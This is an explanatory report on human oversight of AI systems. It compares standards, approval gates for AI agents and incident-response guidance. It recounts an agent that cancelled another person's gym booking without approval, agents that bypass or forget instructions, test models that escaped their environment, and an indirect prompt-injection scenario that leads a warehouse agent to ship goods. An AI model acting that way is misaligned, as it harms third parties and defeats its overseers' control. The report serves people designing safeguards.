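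Control points are the places where a controller can intervene. For the energy company, they might be a button that reopens a complaint, a setting for how readily the system closes one, and a switch that turns off automatic closure. A span of control is the set of controls that someone can use for a particular purpose. The team leader's might include only the button, while the complaints manager's includes all three.

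In a transfer of control, a new controller takes over a set of control points, which ISO/IEC calls engagement, and the old one releases them, which it calls disengagement. The handover doesn't correct earlier errors. Suppose that during a storm the system starts closing complaints about power cuts, and the manager takes over the queue at 2 p.m. The 90 complaints that the system wrongly closed that morning stay closed until somebody reopens them. Someone reading an incident log that records only "manual control from 14:00" could miss this.

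A handover also takes time, and there can be uncertainty on both sides. The manager may not know which customers have already received a reply, and the system may have another batch of replies waiting. TS 8200 therefore recommends designing the handover carefully, ideally so that it causes little interruption to the system or the person taking over.

The specification is useful to software designers, but it does not require human review. ISO/IEC calls controllability "a technical prerequisite of human oversight" and defines a controller as "an authorized human or another external agent". A second program that rechecks the first one's sorting could therefore be the controller, and the energy company could follow the specification closely without anyone reading a complaint.

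Another limit appears in TS 8200's example of a system that evaluates credit applications and blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant won't repay. The system has failed to operate as specified, but it hasn't necessarily entered an unsafe state. Similarly, a wrongly closed complaint can be a failure in a system that is otherwise safe. This is arguable, because a safe state is defined as one that doesn't have or lead to unwanted consequences, and the consequences were certainly unwanted for the customer with the oxygen machine. Still, a company that plans human intervention only for unsafe states could miss the ordinary, individual mistakes that human review is supposed to catch.

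### The draft guide to human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105

ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), should cover more of the human side. According to its Serbian listing, it will give guidance on "human control and monitoring of AI systems" for all types of organisation and throughout a system's life. It extends TS 8200. Its published scope doesn't make clear whether it covers how many outputs to check or what a reviewer needs to know.

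The 12-week ballot on the draft of ISO/IEC 42105 opened on 24 November 2025 and so ended in mid-February 2026. As of early December 2026, ISO and IEC do not appear to have published a final edition, so a vendor that advertises compliance with the standard today is probably following a draft that may still change.

This draft is also easy to confuse with prEN 18229-3, the European draft for the AI Act, because both were open for comment within a year of each other. ISO/IEC 42105 is voluntary international guidance. It is titled only "guidance", so even the final version will probably consist mostly of recommendations.

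### Four outcomes in the NIST framework

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which dates from 2023, is voluntary too. It consists of outcomes, grouped under the headings Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. An outcome describes what should be true of an organisation and leaves the method open. Four of them bear directly on human review, in the wording that NIST uses in its comparison with ISO/IEC 42001:

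- GOVERN 3.2 calls for policies and procedures that define and distinguish people's roles in working with AI systems and overseeing them. The energy company would name who checks closed complaints and who is responsible for the sorting as a whole.
- MAP 3.5 is the most direct. The organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight. "Assesses" is the demanding part, because the company has to judge its process as well as describe it.
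- MANAGE 2.4 covers ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results don't fit its intended use. People must also know whose job this is.
- MANAGE 4.1 covers monitoring after the system goes into use, including appeal and override, input from users, and incident response, on which NIST has separate documents.

"Disengage" can cause a serious misunderstanding because it has different meanings in the two documents. In MANAGE 2.4, people disengage the AI system by taking it out of action. In TS 8200, a controller who disengages gives up control of the system. A procedure that tells the complaints manager to "disengage" during a storm could therefore mean that she should take over or hand back control, depending on which document its author had read.

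How MANAGE 2.4 applies also depends on what the company intended the system to do. If the company bought it to sort complaints correctly, wrong closures are a reason to switch it off. If its documents instead describe the purpose as reducing the number of complaints staff have to answer, a system that closes 250 a day is performing well, even if some of those closures are wrong.

NIST's comparison of its framework with ISO/IEC 42001 matches GOVERN 3.2 partly to the general clause on competence and MANAGE 4.1 partly to the one on internal audit. For MAP 3.5 and MANAGE 2.4, however, it lists only passages in Annex B. A company could apparently meet the general clauses, exclude the related controls with a written reason, and have no specific procedure for switching off its AI system. This reading is tentative because NIST worked from the final draft of the standard and made some errors, such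 as giving B.3.2 two different titles.

NIST may revise the framework. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of the four outcomes above mentions these subjects, although GOVERN 3.1 calls for a diverse team. A contract that cites "MANAGE 2.4" should name the edition, and its drafter should check whether NIST has issued a new one.

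### The energy company writes its rule

The three finished texts could lead the same company to three quite different rules. All of the wording in the middle column is invented.

| Text | A rule the company could write | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | "Every Friday a team leader checks 25 closed complaints and can reopen any of them. Managers review the results once a year." | Any check before closure, a minimum sample and a deadline for correcting mistakes |
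| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | "The complaints manager can turn off automatic closure and take over the queue within ten minutes. The screen shows who is in control." | Any routine reading of complaints, and possibly a human controller |
| NIST framework | "The team leader oversees the sorting, and the complaints manager can turn it off. Customers can ask for a person to look again. We assess this process twice a year." | Checks that no customer has asked for, and any figure for how many mistakes are too many |

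The same company can't yet write a rule under ISO/IEC 42105 with any confidence, as the final wording may differ from the draft.

Now suppose the system closes the complaint about the oxygen machine at nine on Monday morning. Under the first rule, the team leader checks 25 of the week's 1,250 closed complaints, so this one has a 2% chance of being checked, and even then nobody will read it until Friday. Under the second rule, the manager can take over the queue, but she has no reason to do so over one misplaced complaint. The third rule works only if the customer knows about the right to ask for a person and uses it, possibly during a power cut.

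All three rules together would still leave a large gap. A better rule would bar the system from closing a complaint from a household on the company's medical-equipment register until a person has read it. If three of the 250 complaints closed each day come from such households, this would take one employee about ten minutes. The company is well placed to think of this rule because it has the register and knows why it matters. None of the texts prohibits the rule, but none specifically requires it.

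### Can an organisation set a weak rule and still comply?

The energy company can largely decide for itself how much human review to require. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, carries out its own assessment, chooses its own controls and accepts whatever risk remains. The NIST framework similarly bases the amount of risk management on the organisation's risk tolerance (GOVERN 1.3), and even consultation with affected communities happens "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance" (MEASURE 1.3). A company that tolerates a lot of risk to other people can therefore justify very little review.

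Supporters of the approach can point to several constraints that make this harder than it sounds. The impact assessment has to consider the consequences for individuals and society, so the company can't look only at its own costs. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on carrying out this assessment. The company must also design its risk assessment so that repeated assessments can give "consistent, valid and comparable results". If it calls a power cut life-threatening in its safety plan and a "minor inconvenience" in its AI risk assessment, an auditor has good reason to object.

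Managers also have to put their names to the result. They must approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk, which is uncomfortable when the plan says in plain words that nobody will read certain complaints. Responsibility doesn't end with them. ISO/IEC's *Governance implications of the use of artificial intelligence by organizations* (2022), a guide for boards and other governing bodies, states that the governing body remains accountable for everything the organisation does and can't delegate this accountability. (By "oversight", this guide means monitoring how the organisation carries out its policies, which a board could do without anyone checking a single AI output.)

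Corrective action in ISO/IEC 42001 means removing the cause of a failure to meet a requirement and preventing it from happening again. If the weekly check was supposed to catch dangerous closures and missed one, the company has to fix what caused the miss, not just apologise to the customer.

These constraints work well against carelessness. A company that had never thought about medical equipment would probably discover the problem during an honest impact assessment. The constraints are much weaker against a company that has thought about it and prefers the cheaper rule, because ISO/IEC 42001 defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. If the plan is to check 25 complaints every Friday and find fewer than three mistakes, a team leader who checks 25 and finds two has met it, even though the check may miss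 98% of the wrongly closed complaints.

An audit has the same weakness, because an auditor compares evidence with criteria, and many of those criteria come from the company's own documents. The auditor can ask why the sample is so small and may find the answer unconvincing, but the standard's general clauses set no minimum sample size. Management review helps only if the managers want to know about the mistakes, and they may be the same people who accepted the risk.

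A regulator can narrow an organisation's choice of review process without imposing the same rule on everyone. *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK data protection regulator (the ICO), lists ways to meet the ICO's expectations. These include logging each decision to challenge or override the system, along with what the reviewer considered, and testing the review process on a sample of decisions. The ICO also expects documented controls to stop reviewers from introducing their own errors, which could affect the system's later decisions.

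For the energy company, such a test could resemble AESIA's forced-error mode. The company could add 20 complaints with known answers to the Friday sample, five of them dangerous, and count how many the team leader reopens. It would still set its own pass mark, but it would have a test result to support its argument. ISO/IEC 42001 expressly allows the company to take additional controls like this one from existing sources.

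## Approval before high-impact actions: guidance on AI agents

The energy company's Friday check is useful only because someone can still reopen a complaint the system closed on Monday. Suppose the company replaces its sorting system with an AI agent that handles complaints from start to finish. An agent uses an AI model to plan a task and carries it out with tools, which are other software it can operate. For a complaint about a wrong bill, it might look up the customer, check the meter readings, pay a refund, email the customer, delete a duplicate account and write a two-line summary for the team leader.

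An AI agent's final output is often a report on things it has already done. By contrast, a person can examine a ranked list of CVs or a proposed insulin dose before anything happens. If an agent deleted the wrong account, its summary may still read well. Even if a team leader spots the mistake, the record is gone and any email the agent sent has arrived.

Errors also accumulate across an agent's steps. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads it to order far too much or too little stock in later steps. Someone who reviews only the last step could miss the error because the order matches the invented figure.

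### The case for approval gates

IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "impractical at scale", as approving every dose was for the faster insulin pump. If the energy company's agent handles 50 complaints a day with 40 steps each, reviewers would have to approve 2,000 steps a day. At 30 seconds each, that would take almost 17 hours, mostly spent on harmless steps such as opening a customer's file.

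Suppose that only 40 of those steps are large refunds or deletions. An employee could spend three minutes on each and finish in two hours. The best argument for approval gates is that they let people focus on the few actions that are costly or irreversible while the agent does the rest by itself. Waiting an extra hour for a refund is a nuisance, but it is less serious than losing an account history that may be impossible to recover.

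An approval gate also has an advantage over watching the agent on a screen. An agent can delete an account in less than a second, so an observer would have to anticipate the mistake to prevent it.

In a sound design, the approval check is separate from the agent's AI model. When the model requests an action, another program compares the request with a list of actions that need approval. If the action is on the list, the program holds it and shows it to a person. A simpler method is to put a rule such as "always ask before deleting anything" in the agent's instructions. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study of a popular agent platform, recommends the separate program where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" its instructions.

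### What six cyber agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with CISA and the NSA from the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance was published on 1 May 2026.

The agencies recommend preventing agents from taking high-impact actions without a person's approval. These actions include resetting systems, deleting critical records and sending data out of the organisation's network (network egress). They also recommend holding any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it.

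In one invented scenario from the guidance, a company has an agent that installs software updates on all its devices. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. Requiring human approval for log deletion would have blocked the deletion without delaying the patch.

The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise the approval requirement would depend on the judgement it is meant to check. An agent that mistakes a customer's only account for a duplicate will probably also consider deleting it harmless. ASD and its partners do want agents to stop and consult a person when a situation is uncertain, which seems to give agents some of the decision. The two recommendations are compatible if an agent can add an approval step but never remove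 one.

To decide which of an agent's actions need approval, an organisation should classify them by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The agencies leave the scale and the cut-off to the organisation. They suggest that several AI agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that only high-stakes actions also need a person's approval.

They advise putting reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. Their "rollback" recommendation, however, is to return the system to an earlier, well-understood behaviour. This would stop the energy company's agent from deleting more accounts, but it wouldn't restore those already deleted.

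Organisations should also give an agent more freedom gradually. The energy company might let its agent only draft refunds for the first month, then let it pay refunds under €20. It would raise that limit if the results were good and lower it after a failure. For now, the agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

The document consists of non-binding recommendations. According to its disclaimer, the material is general and should not be treated as legal advice.

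### How Australia and Singapore differ

The *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, which Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) wrote for public bodies, relies more on people monitoring agents. One criterion, marked "must", requires oversight by a human in the loop or a human on the loop. The introduction recommends human oversight "such as" the on-the-loop model. In its announcement of 4 June, DTA (2026) similarly emphasised that authorised staff can monitor agents in real time, adjust their actions, and pause or stop them.

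The mandatory criterion includes human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions, but doesn't specify that it must happen before the action. DTA lists approvals for high-impact tools, and safeguards to stop agents from bypassing approvals, under its "should" criteria. A public body could apparently meet the "must" on oversight by having an official monitor the agent on a dashboard, even though the official could do little about an email the agent had already sent.

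DTA describes the whole addendum, including the "must", as best-practice guidance, yet expects public bodies to apply it together with the main standard. The addendum doesn't contradict the six-agency guidance, and a cautious public body could easily follow both by monitoring most of the agent's work and requiring approval before a few actions.

Singapore's framework is guidance for organisations, which the government launched in January 2026 and IMDA revised in May. It has the most detailed account of where the gates should go. IMDA suggests approval for four kinds of action:

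- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, making a payment or sending a message.
- Atypical actions, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Actions that the user has chosen to control, such as purchases above a certain amount.

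The atypical category is especially useful because the designer doesn't have to predict the exact action. IMDA also recommends that the system refuse by default when an agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers, or when it can't reach the human supervisor.

### The gym waiting list

In August 2026 an Australian man, identified only as Andrew, told ABC News that an agent he had asked to book his morning workouts found a way to book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. He was using OpenClaw, the platform in IMDA's case study, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

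*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) describes how Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class, asked an AI agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place. The gym's software accepted the cancellation, which moved Andrew to third. When he asked the agent to undo it, it replied that it couldn't add the person back.

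Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers doubted his story. It is still a useful test for approval gates, because it could happen with an ordinary system and a user who means no harm. In its response to the report, ASD (2026) noted that the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal.

An approval gate at the final booking would have come too late, because the other customer lost their place during a test, before Andrew had a place in the class. The table compares some earlier positions for the gate.

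| The agent must ask before it... | Would this have protected the other customer? | What else would need approval? |
|---|---|---|
| changes anything on the gym's system | Yes, if Andrew understood the request and refused | Every ordinary booking |
| cancels any reservation | Yes, on the same condition | Cancellations of Andrew's own classes |
| does anything irreversible | Only if someone had classified the cancellation as irreversible | Very little at a gym |
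| changes another person's reservation | Yes, if the software could tell whose reservation it was | Almost nothing |

The approval gate on other people's reservations looks best, but a designer was least likely to think of it. The gym's software had no check to stop a member from cancelling a stranger's place, though a designer would reasonably have assumed it did. OpenClaw is a general assistant, so its developers couldn't have listed every action on every booking site.

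The broader danger was easier to foresee. Schneier had been using similar hypothetical examples in his talks. A designer who had never thought about waiting lists could still have made a rule for any action that affects someone other than the user.

In this case, though, Andrew was best placed to make that rule. At a company, designers, operators and users are often different people, but someone who sets up an assistant at home may have to classify its actions alone. In its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), Singapore's cyber security agency (CSA) had advised individuals in May to identify steps that need human approval, "especially for high-stakes and irreversible actions", but few people would have put a gym class in either group.

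After the incident, ASD recommended that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly those that may involve third-party services or other users. The mention of other users fits this case well, but third-party services is a much broader category that includes every booking at this gym. Andrew would have to approve each booking, which removes much of the reason for having the agent, and he might soon stop reading the requests.

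ASD also repeated its advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks. This advice wouldn't have helped, because booking a gym class is a very low-risk task and the risk came from one action the agent chose along the way.

### Why it is hard to classify actions in advance

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that across dozens of AI breaches, people set the objective and the agents improvised the means. This complicates approval gates, because a list of actions that need approval can only include those that somebody anticipated.

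The same action can also be harmless or harmful depending on its target. "Cancel reservation" is fine for Andrew's own class and wrong for somebody else's. If the gate's program reads only the name of the action, it can't distinguish the two cases.

Some tools can do so many things that their names are almost useless for deciding which actions need approval. An agent that operates a web browser can do nearly anything a person can do online by clicking and typing. Requiring approval for every click would interrupt everything the agent does, but without that requirement, a payment could go through like any other click. IMDA describes how the Chinese company Tencent handles a similar problem in its coding agent, which lets users permanently approve a type of command, such as one that fetches a web page. If a later command starts the same way but also writes an unexpected file, the system can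 ask for approval again. This works as long as the software recognises the addition as suspicious.

The Singapore framework gives the example of Dayos, a company that sells automation software and uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets and requests for access, fell into the lowest tier. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them biweekly. For another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between systems, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

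Dayos's scheme is sensible and much more specific than most guidance. But it classifies access requests as fully reversible, when only the permission itself can be reversed. If the agent gives the wrong person access to the salary files, the company can withdraw that access after the next audit, but the person may already have read them. The user has to confirm the agent's proposal before the agent closes the request, but an impostor would confirm it too.

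Small actions can also add up to a large loss. If the energy company's agent may pay refunds under €20 without approval, and a fault makes it pay 300 refunds of €19, the company loses €5,700 and no payment triggers a review. A limit on the daily total would catch this, but the company has to add it separately.

### Limits and reversible design

Designers can reduce this problem by limiting an agent's permissions to the minimum that its task requires, as the six agencies recommend. Andrew's agent needed to read the timetable, book classes for Andrew and cancel his bookings. A separate program that allowed only these three actions would have stopped the agent from cancelling a stranger's place, even if nobody had anticipated that. To list the permitted actions, a designer has to understand the job, which is much easier than predicting everything that could go wrong.

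A person can also approve limits on what an agent may do instead of approving each action. In another of IMDA's examples, the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total of the bank transfer. The hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The director gives one approval a month instead of one for every salary, but a mistake that keeps the total within the maximum, such as two employees receiving each other's pay, could still get through.

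Making actions reversible shortens the list further. The energy company could have its agent archive accounts for 30 days instead of deleting them immediately, hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, and pay refunds at the end of the day. Most of the 40 daily approvals might then become unnecessary, and the employee could spend longer on the few very large refunds that remain. Someone would still have to check the archive before the 30 days were up, because otherwise it would only delay the deletion.

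This reply is largely convincing for systems that the organisation controls, but weaker for an agent that works on other people's systems. Andrew, for example, couldn't add an undo button to the gym's software. IMDA advises that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, and Andrew had no authority over a stranger's reservation. But the gym's software didn't enforce that limit for anyone. A proper check in the software would have protected the other customer from Andrew's agent and from a person who found the same flaw.

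Tight limits also make an agent less useful. People like OpenClaw because it can access their files, messages and applications, and its default settings are permissive. IMDA accepts a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, and asks users to decide deliberately how much risk to accept instead of overlooking the defaults.

Some agents may also find a way around a limit. In a July 2026 notice, ASD (2026) described an OpenAI test in which models escaped their test environment and reached the internet, partly by exploiting an unknown flaw in third-party software. OpenAI had deliberately left its usual safeguards off. Still, requiring approval for outbound network traffic does little if data can leave by another route. The six agencies therefore recommend regularly testing whether an agent can bypass its human approval steps.

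## Who decides during an AI incident: people and automation in response guidance

When an agent exceeds its limits, or nobody has set any, the damage may happen while no one is watching. For example, a manufacturer might use an AI agent to plan production, ship goods and read reports from outside the company. If a report one night contained text telling the agent to ship an unauthorised order, the agent could treat that text as an instruction and start the warehouse line, and the goods could be gone before staff notice. Security specialists call this attack indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants the instruction in material the AI system reads.

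This fictional case comes from the *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), by Japan's AI Safety Institute. Should software stop the shipment by itself, or wake somebody up and wait for a decision? Who decides when the agent may ship goods again?

### The response cycle

Much of the guidance on AI incidents builds on SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) rewrote it for its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. The work has six steps, which might look like this in the warehouse:

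1. Prepare. The company decides who may stop the agent, and makes sure that it logs what the agent reads and does.
2. Detect and analyse. Someone, or some program, notices that the night's shipment isn't in the production plan and looks for the reason.
3. Contain. The company stops the harm from spreading, for instance by cutting the agent off from the shipping system.
4. Remove the cause. It deletes the report and changes the agent so that text in a report can't trigger a shipment.
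5. Recover. It tests the agent and lets it ship goods again.
6. Learn. It updates its plan with what went wrong.

The previous version, from 2012, arranged these steps in a cycle of four phases, one of which combined containment, removal of the cause and recovery. Incidents were relatively rare then, and response and recovery usually took a day or two. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months, so they treat incident response as part of everyday risk management. Preparation falls under the functions Govern, Identify and Protect, and the incident itself under Detect, Respond and Recover. Lessons can come from any of the six at any time. If the manufacturer's security team learns at 3 a.m. that the report came through a supplier's website, it should check the other reports from that website immediately instead of waiting to raise the matter at a meeting next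 month.

The guide fits some AI incidents better than others. Its definition of an incident covers events that threaten information or information systems "without lawful authority", or that violate laws or security policies. The injected shipment meets this definition, but a shipment of the wrong goods because the agent misread a date may not.

Many AI failures have no attacker. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, of which 95% were unintentional. The share may be lower now, since the analysis predates agents that act on whatever they read. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from NIST and the US government's AI standards centre, proposes separate work on attacks on AI systems and on harm from misuse or malfunction.

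### What the NIST guide leaves to people

Each entry in the guide has the label "R" for a recommendation (something an organisation should do), "C" for a consideration (something it should consider doing) or "N" for a note. Private companies can use the guide voluntarily.

Nelson and colleagues list automatic containment only as a consideration, suggesting that software could quarantine malware or move an infected computer to an isolated network without waiting for anyone. They also suggest that companies consider letting outside parties, such as an internet provider, act automatically on their behalf. However, they make it a recommendation to let incident handlers choose and carry out containment actions manually, "instead of or in addition to" automated ones. The manufacturer could therefore follow the guide with software that blocks a shipment in a second, as long as its staff can also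 intervene. The guide does not call for a person's approval before the software acts.

The guide is less definite about who may shut down an important system. It says senior leaders "may have" the authority to decide on actions such as shutting down or rebuilding critical services. According to the guide, most incident response policies specify which roles can disconnect or shut down equipment, and everyone with a duty in the response should have the authority to carry it out.

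Some decisions need more judgement than a shutdown. Nelson and colleagues describe evaluating an incident's risk and priority as perhaps the most critical decision points in the process. Another decision is whether to stop an attacker at once or watch for a while to gather evidence. They warn that the delay can be dangerous and want the response team to discuss it with the legal department first. Automatic containment removes this choice, but that matters little for the warehouse, because watching would mean letting the goods leave.

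People have a clearer role in recovery. Everyone involved should know which authorisations each part of the recovery plan requires, and the guide lets each organisation decide who gives them. Before a restored system goes back online, the team should verify that the repair is correct and adequate, and the system's owners should help confirm that it works normally.

### CoSAI's framework, phase by phase

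The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS, with editors from companies including Cisco, IBM and Microsoft. Its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts the NIST cycle to AI systems. OASIS classes the framework as a "non-standards track" document, not a standard.

People appear in every phase, but the items differ in weight.

| Phase | What people do | Status of the item |
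|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Define roles, authorities and decision thresholds | Part of the outline plan |
| Detection and analysis | Review interactions that software has flagged, and sample high-risk operations | Considerations |
| Containment | Check outputs or actions for a time, as a "human in the loop" | One example of a temporary guardrail |
| Containment | The incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline | Example for each organisation to adapt |
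| Recovery | Leaders approve key stages | Implementation guidance |
| Learning | Teams hold a review within one to two weeks of resolution | Implementation guidance |

None of the items is a requirement, and the two items of implementation guidance are the closest to recommendations. The word "MUST" appears in one of the framework's tables, but it concerns which activities belong in which type of machine-readable response plan.

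Reviewing flagged interactions and sampling high-risk operations catch different mistakes. If the software detects the injected text, it flags the report and an analyst looks at it, but it may miss an attack that uses new wording. Then only someone who happens to check a sample of shipping orders will notice. A sample taken the next morning would come too late to stop that night's truck. CoSAI doesn't set a sample size.

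In the example table, the incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline. An AI engineer does the technical work, legal staff give advice, and the communications team is informed. This is sensible, but the table doesn't specify whether the engineer may act before the commander responds. A company that copies the table should add a line about that.

Unlike the approval gates in ordinary guidance on agents, this human-in-the-loop step starts only after something has gone wrong. The manufacturer could let its agent continue planning while an employee confirms every shipment, then drop the confirmations once the cause of the incident is gone.

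CoSAI also does not specify the "key recovery stages". The manufacturer might choose the point when the agent may read outside reports again and the point when it may ship again. The one to two weeks allowed for the review start when the incident is resolved. If recovery takes two months, the review could take place ten weeks after the shipment, when the night shift may have forgotten much of what happened. Following NIST's advice to share lessons as they come up would help.

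### Deciding before the system goes live

Brennen is a senior researcher at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The 2026 slides present In-Q-Tel's guidebook, which the slides appear to date to 2024. AI systems are so complicated that finding out why one has failed can take weeks. Before deployment, every AI system therefore needs a short-term containment plan that describes what to do with the system during those weeks.

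The slides separately list nine topics for an organisation's response policy, including who makes decisions during an incident, who is accountable for the response, and when to keep watching a problem instead of stopping it. Brennen sets the deadline "prior to deployment" for the containment plan but not for these topics. In practice, the decision-makers also have to be chosen by then, because a plan to switch off the agent is useless until somebody has permission to carry it out.

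For the warehouse, such a plan could be quite short:

- If the agent sends a shipping order that isn't in the approved production plan, it loses access to the shipping system.
- Until it gets that access back, the night shift ships only what a planner approved before 6 p.m.
- The operations director or a named deputy can restore access.

Somebody could write down these three decisions in an hour before an incident, but making them during one at night would involve several phone calls. Saul (2026), who runs the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers with security incidents, similarly finds in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that the fastest responders have prepared better in three areas, including containment decisions, rather than having more tools or bigger teams. This is one team's experience, but it suggests that some of the delay blamed on human decisions comes from making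 them too late.

### NIST's unfinished profile for AI

NIST is working on guidance specifically for AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published an initial preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, also known as IR 8596, on 16 December 2025. The draft covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and defence against attackers who use AI.

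For incident response, the draft calls for measures such as analysing model logs and suspending the autonomy of compromised AI systems, according to the AI Safety Institute. Suspending autonomy is milder than switching a system off, since the manufacturer's agent could still propose shipments but not carry them out by itself. If an employee then decided on each proposal, this would be much the same as CoSAI's temporary human in the loop. The institute's short summary doesn't identify who should order or end the suspension.

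The draft may still change substantially. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release a fuller public draft later in the year. It held three online working sessions in April and May, including one on extending the technical content. As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have released that draft, and the project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The new name presumably follows from the presidential order on "superintelligence".

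### The case for systems that contain themselves

The AI Safety Institute doubts that fixed procedures and manual work can keep up with AI systems, partly because of speed but mostly because it is hard to know what to stop.

In a conventional incident, responders isolate something with clear boundaries, such as a laptop, a server or a user account. An AI agent combines a model, a memory, outside data and other companies' software, and the combination can change from one task to the next, so a written procedure may name the wrong component within months. Analysts also can't easily reproduce the problem, because the same model may respond differently the second time. The safe choice is then to shut down everything, including work unrelated to the attack. If this happens often enough, the company gives up on the agent, as the manufacturer does in the institute's scenario without good controls,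 where it goes back to human-operated systems.

Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity agrees with part of this diagnosis. In an abstract for a workshop that NIST (2026) organised in May, he argues that the classical response cycle still applies to AI, but that agents create a weakness in every phase. For example, conventional containment works on the network, but containing an agent requires limiting what it has permission to do.

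The institute bases its answer on two abilities, observability and controllability. Observability is how well an organisation can follow, in real time, the system's state, its data and the basis for its decisions. Controllability is how far the organisation can limit the effects of the system's behaviour as the situation requires. Combining the two gives four possible situations.

| | The company can control the agent | The company can't control the agent |
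|---|---|---|
| It can observe the agent | Ideal: it sees that a report triggered the order, and blocks only that order | Limited control: it watches the order go through |
| It can't observe the agent | Limited observation: it can stop the agent but doesn't know the cause, so it stops too much | Unmanaged: it finds out when the goods are gone |

The grid doesn't distinguish between control by a person and control by software. A company could reach the ideal corner with nobody on duty, and the institute clearly hopes some companies will do this.

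It proposes an "AI as an Incident Judge", a second AI system that works out what has gone wrong and decides how much to stop. The process would run as follows:

1. Monitoring detects abnormal behaviour in the agent.
2. The Judge consults records of the agent's components, their history and the connections between them.
3. From these it infers the cause and how far the problem has spread.
4. It selects the smallest set of control actions that would contain the problem.
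5. Software around the agent, which holds a register of predefined containment measures, carries out the decision. It might disable one function or switch to another model.
6. The system stores the outcome, so that it can respond faster and more precisely next time.

The AI Safety Institute imagines a closed loop that runs automatically from detection through containment to recovery, with none of the six steps requiring a person's consent. In another of its scenarios, software traces a company's bad business decisions to mislabelled training data, isolates the affected parts and restores the model before any person intervenes. People still have a role. Somebody presumably has to decide which measures go into the register at the start, and the institute wants a protected control interface that keeps working during an anomaly.

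The appendix "Confirmation Flow for CAIO" (chief AI officer) is a checklist for deciding whether to adopt the concept as a whole. It does not ask the officer to approve anything during an incident. Its five yes-or-no questions ask, for instance, whether the officer understands what AI risks could do to the business and recognises the need for a budget. A "no" leads to the relevant chapter, and five "yes" answers lead to serious consideration of the concept.

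The proposal is a concept, and the institute presents much of it as a future outlook. Its scenarios illustrate what such a system might achieve, but they do not test how often an Incident Judge would find the right cause.

### The warehouse under both approaches

Suppose the agent reads the report at 2:00 and sends the order at 2:01, and the truck leaves at 2:40. An alert goes out with the order. The analyst on call needs 15 minutes to get to a computer and another 20 to understand the problem. Reaching the incident commander takes 10 more. The decision to stop the shipment comes at 2:46, six minutes after the truck leaves. If containment has to wait for a person, the institute is right that the response is too slow.

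However, CoSAI's framework doesn't make containment wait. It includes sample playbooks, which set out response steps for people or software to carry out, and one of them deals with prompt injection. Software scans users' messages, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack patterns. What happens next depends on where it finds one:

- In a user's message, the playbook suspends the session and alerts a person, who reviews the history.
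- In a retrieved document, it filters the document, removes content or ranks it lower.
- In the agent's configuration, it takes the agent offline.

Each path continues with an alert to the security team and an entry in the incident log, so software acts first in this example too.

In the warehouse case, the outside report is most likely a retrieved document, so the playbook would have the software clean up the report but leave the agent running. This works if the software finds the text before the agent reads it. It would not help at 2:02, because the order has already gone to the warehouse. Elsewhere in the framework, CoSAI lists disabling tools as a measure for agents, which is more suitable here. The manufacturer would have to add that measure to the playbook, along with a command that cancels the order.

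In the institute's ideal version, the incident response AI analyses the agent's logs and finds the abnormal command in the report. A policy engine, a program that applies preset rules, blocks the shipment without interrupting the agent's other work. Reassured, the managers expand the agent's role, and the warehouse can run at night without staff.

The table marks who makes each decision. The entries for CoSAI assume that the manufacturer adopts its examples and makes the change above.

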